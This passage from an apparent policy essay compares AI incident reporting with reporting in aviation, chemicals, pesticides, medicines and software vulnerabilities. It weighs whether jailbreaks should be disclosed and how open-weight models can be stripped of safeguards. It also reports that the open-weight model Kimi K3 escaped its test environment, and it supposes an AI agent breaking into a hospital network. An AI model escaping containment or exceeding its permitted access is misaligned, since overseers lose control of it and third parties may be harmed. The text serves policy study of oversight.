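Findings about a particular model's quirks are the most likely to become outdated, while lessons about a developer's working practices and test systems can still apply to its next model. Releasing a new model doesn't fix a rushed schedule, and if the test network is still open, the new model can get out the same way the old one could. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters in aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance. The hazards it identifies include constant rush, misaligned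 incentives, compliance for show and standards that are easy to game. Its remedies include senior safety posts and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning staff who find fault with everything.

### Reports that teach attackers

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. If an incident database published one in full, readers could try it the same day. A pilot's account of a confusing taxiway sign carries no such risk. Wei and Heim say that sharing safety hazards is critical to learning, but that sharing security weaknesses, and perhaps examples of misuse, can be dangerous.

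Both older industries withhold some security information. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to American chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios because it feared terrorists would use them to choose targets. Aviation authorities don't publish everything they know about getting a weapon past airport screening.

The software industry has a more detailed answer, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the details usually become public once a fix is ready. This suits AI less well because, as Wei and Heim point out, engineers can patch a security flaw, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A developer might block one jailbreak while many rewordings of it still work, so there might never be a complete fix to wait for before publishing.

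A database could leave out the exact words of a jailbreak and still report which safeguard failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and what harm followed. That would be enough for most lessons about staffing and monitoring. But engineers at other companies couldn't test the jailbreak on their own models unless they received it through a private channel.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers can't recall a model after releasing it this way, and that users can get around its safeguards with further training. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, warned in 2024 that people could use such models and altered versions of them to do harm without the developer's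 knowledge.

This undermines rules that require developers to report incidents. One such law, New York's RAISE Act, defines the models it covers by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, and Zhang wrote their October 2026 memo in response to it. They argue that reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain, because developers can't observe incidents with open models. They would also base risk assessments on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, rather than on training compute.

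In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would not see it, and the criminal would not report it. The owners of infected computers might report it if they had somewhere to do so.

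Most open models have an operator, even if the developer doesn't know who it is. A hospital that runs one on its own servers controls the system and could report on it. Chemical law already works this way. If chlorine leaks at a waterworks, Seveso III requires the waterworks, not the company that made the chlorine, to report it.

The comparison with chemical plants fails for small operators. Seveso III can exempt a site with a few kilograms of chlorine because a small stock can do only limited damage. But one person with a capable open model and a rented server may be able to do a great deal of damage, so an AI rule that exempted small operators would leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

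Aviation's rule for altered copies depends on knowing where the copies are. Under the eCFR, an airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft after its owner has modified the affected part. If the change interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. Downloaded AI models have no equivalent of the FAA's aircraft register. *Beyond Training* finds that further training can remove the controls built into a model, although controls on an outside platform may survive. Cloud companies and the sites that distribute models may therefore be better placed than developers to report incidents, at least for copies that run on their machines.

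The companies arguing about open models also have a commercial interest in the answer. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers of such models lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, reply that closer scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. Amazon, the Linux Foundation and other signatories of an industry letter, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while many researchers can examine an open one.

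Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to notice, but once someone notices one, an investigator can rerun the model without the developer's permission. Rerunning it helps only if the operator kept the logs and a copy of any altered version. Tech Policy Press reports that security researchers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems. No one can say how often copies on private machines have done the same.

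### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim made the most systematic comparison of AI with older industries. They chose nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then drew up a framework of seven dimensions from the research literature, classified reporting systems from each industry and looked for common practices that might suit AI. The table sets out the framework and applies it to two systems, NASA's reporting system for pilots (ASRS) and the EU's database of chemical accidents (eMARS).

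| Dimension | Options | ASRS | eMARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees or governments | Employees, to an agency that doesn't regulate them | National authorities, to EU bodies |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses; no accidents | Major accidents and a few near misses |
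| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory above the thresholds |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential until NASA removes the name | Open |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A public database |

The two systems differ on most rows, so a proposal to "copy aviation" or "copy chemical safety" leaves most of the design undecided.

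Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries had reporting systems besides independent databases, whereas AI had relied mainly on independent ones. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. This suggests that most complaints about AI will go to the company whose app the person was using, which may not have made the model. China requires providers of generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim).

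Loopholes mattered as much as thresholds. Some American states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same faults it had disputed.

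Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary programmes suit AI. They cite competition between developers and the lack of unions. They also point out that aviation incidents stay within one industry, while harm from general-purpose AI crosses many and involves far more people who might report it. They worry, too, that an agency as close to AI companies as the FAA is to airlines could end up serving those companies. House staff blamed that kind of closeness for the FAA's weak oversight of the 737 MAX.

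Wei and Heim chose industries whose reporting systems were already robust, so their study can describe what such systems have in common but can't show which features made them work. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they acknowledge that other kinds of regulation might achieve more. Chemical plants are not among the nine industries, although pesticides and workplace safety are closely related.

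### Pesticides, medicines and software flaws

**Pesticides** resemble AI in how widely they spread. Farmers, farmworkers, neighbours and people who eat the crop may all be exposed, and they won't necessarily tell the manufacturer. American pesticide reporting therefore draws on farmworkers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. Local offices pass reports up to state and national ones, and in layered systems like this the lower levels can filter out cases that matter only locally. An AI version could take reports from schools, banks, clinics and consumer groups. It would also cover open models, because victims can report harm without knowing who ran the system.

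The comparison is imperfect because pesticide poisoning is often easier to trace than harm from AI. A laboratory may find traces of a pesticide in a patient's blood, and the container names the product, but a person denied a loan by an AI system may not know that AI was involved. The network also relies on doctors and poison centres that would exist anyway, and no equivalent profession sees most of the people harmed by AI.

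**Drug side-effect reporting** deals better with uncertain causes. Regulators record an illness without proof that a drug caused it, then look for a pattern, often by checking whether the illness makes up a larger share of reports for that drug than for others. The US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch is a single system with different forms for different kinds of reporter. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers submit 90% of its reports because the law requires them to.

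The same method could work for chatbots. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, and 20 of them (10%) mention self-harm. Of 10,000 reports about all other chatbots, 200 (2%) do. The first chatbot's share is five times as high, so it deserves investigation. This calculation doesn't require the number of users, which AI databases usually lack. A high ratio doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed anyone, because a chatbot for lonely teenagers will attract more such reports than one for accountants, and a famous lawsuit could prompt many more.

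Drug reporting also relies on a stable product. Every tablet of a given strength should contain the same amount of the same drug, while a chatbot can give two users different answers and its developer can change it overnight. A report would need the date and the model version to be of much use, but a user may know only the date.

**Vulnerability lists** such as CVE are the best fit for a flaw shared by every copy of a system. A single identifier covers all copies of the affected software, and coordinated disclosure addresses the risk that publishing a flaw will teach attackers to use it. The 2026 break-ins fit this approach fairly well, because an open network connection is a specific fault that engineers can fix. Tessa's advice fits badly, because there was no single line of code to repair and a list of flaws doesn't record who was hurt.

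Pesticide reporting is therefore the best model for finding scattered victims, drug reporting for judging uncertain causes, and vulnerability lists for tracking faults shared by many copies of a system. Running all three for AI would risk duplicate reporting, which is already a problem in American cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, across 22 agencies. A company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network could have to file the same information several times, unless the agencies agreed beforehand on one form and on who would pass it on.
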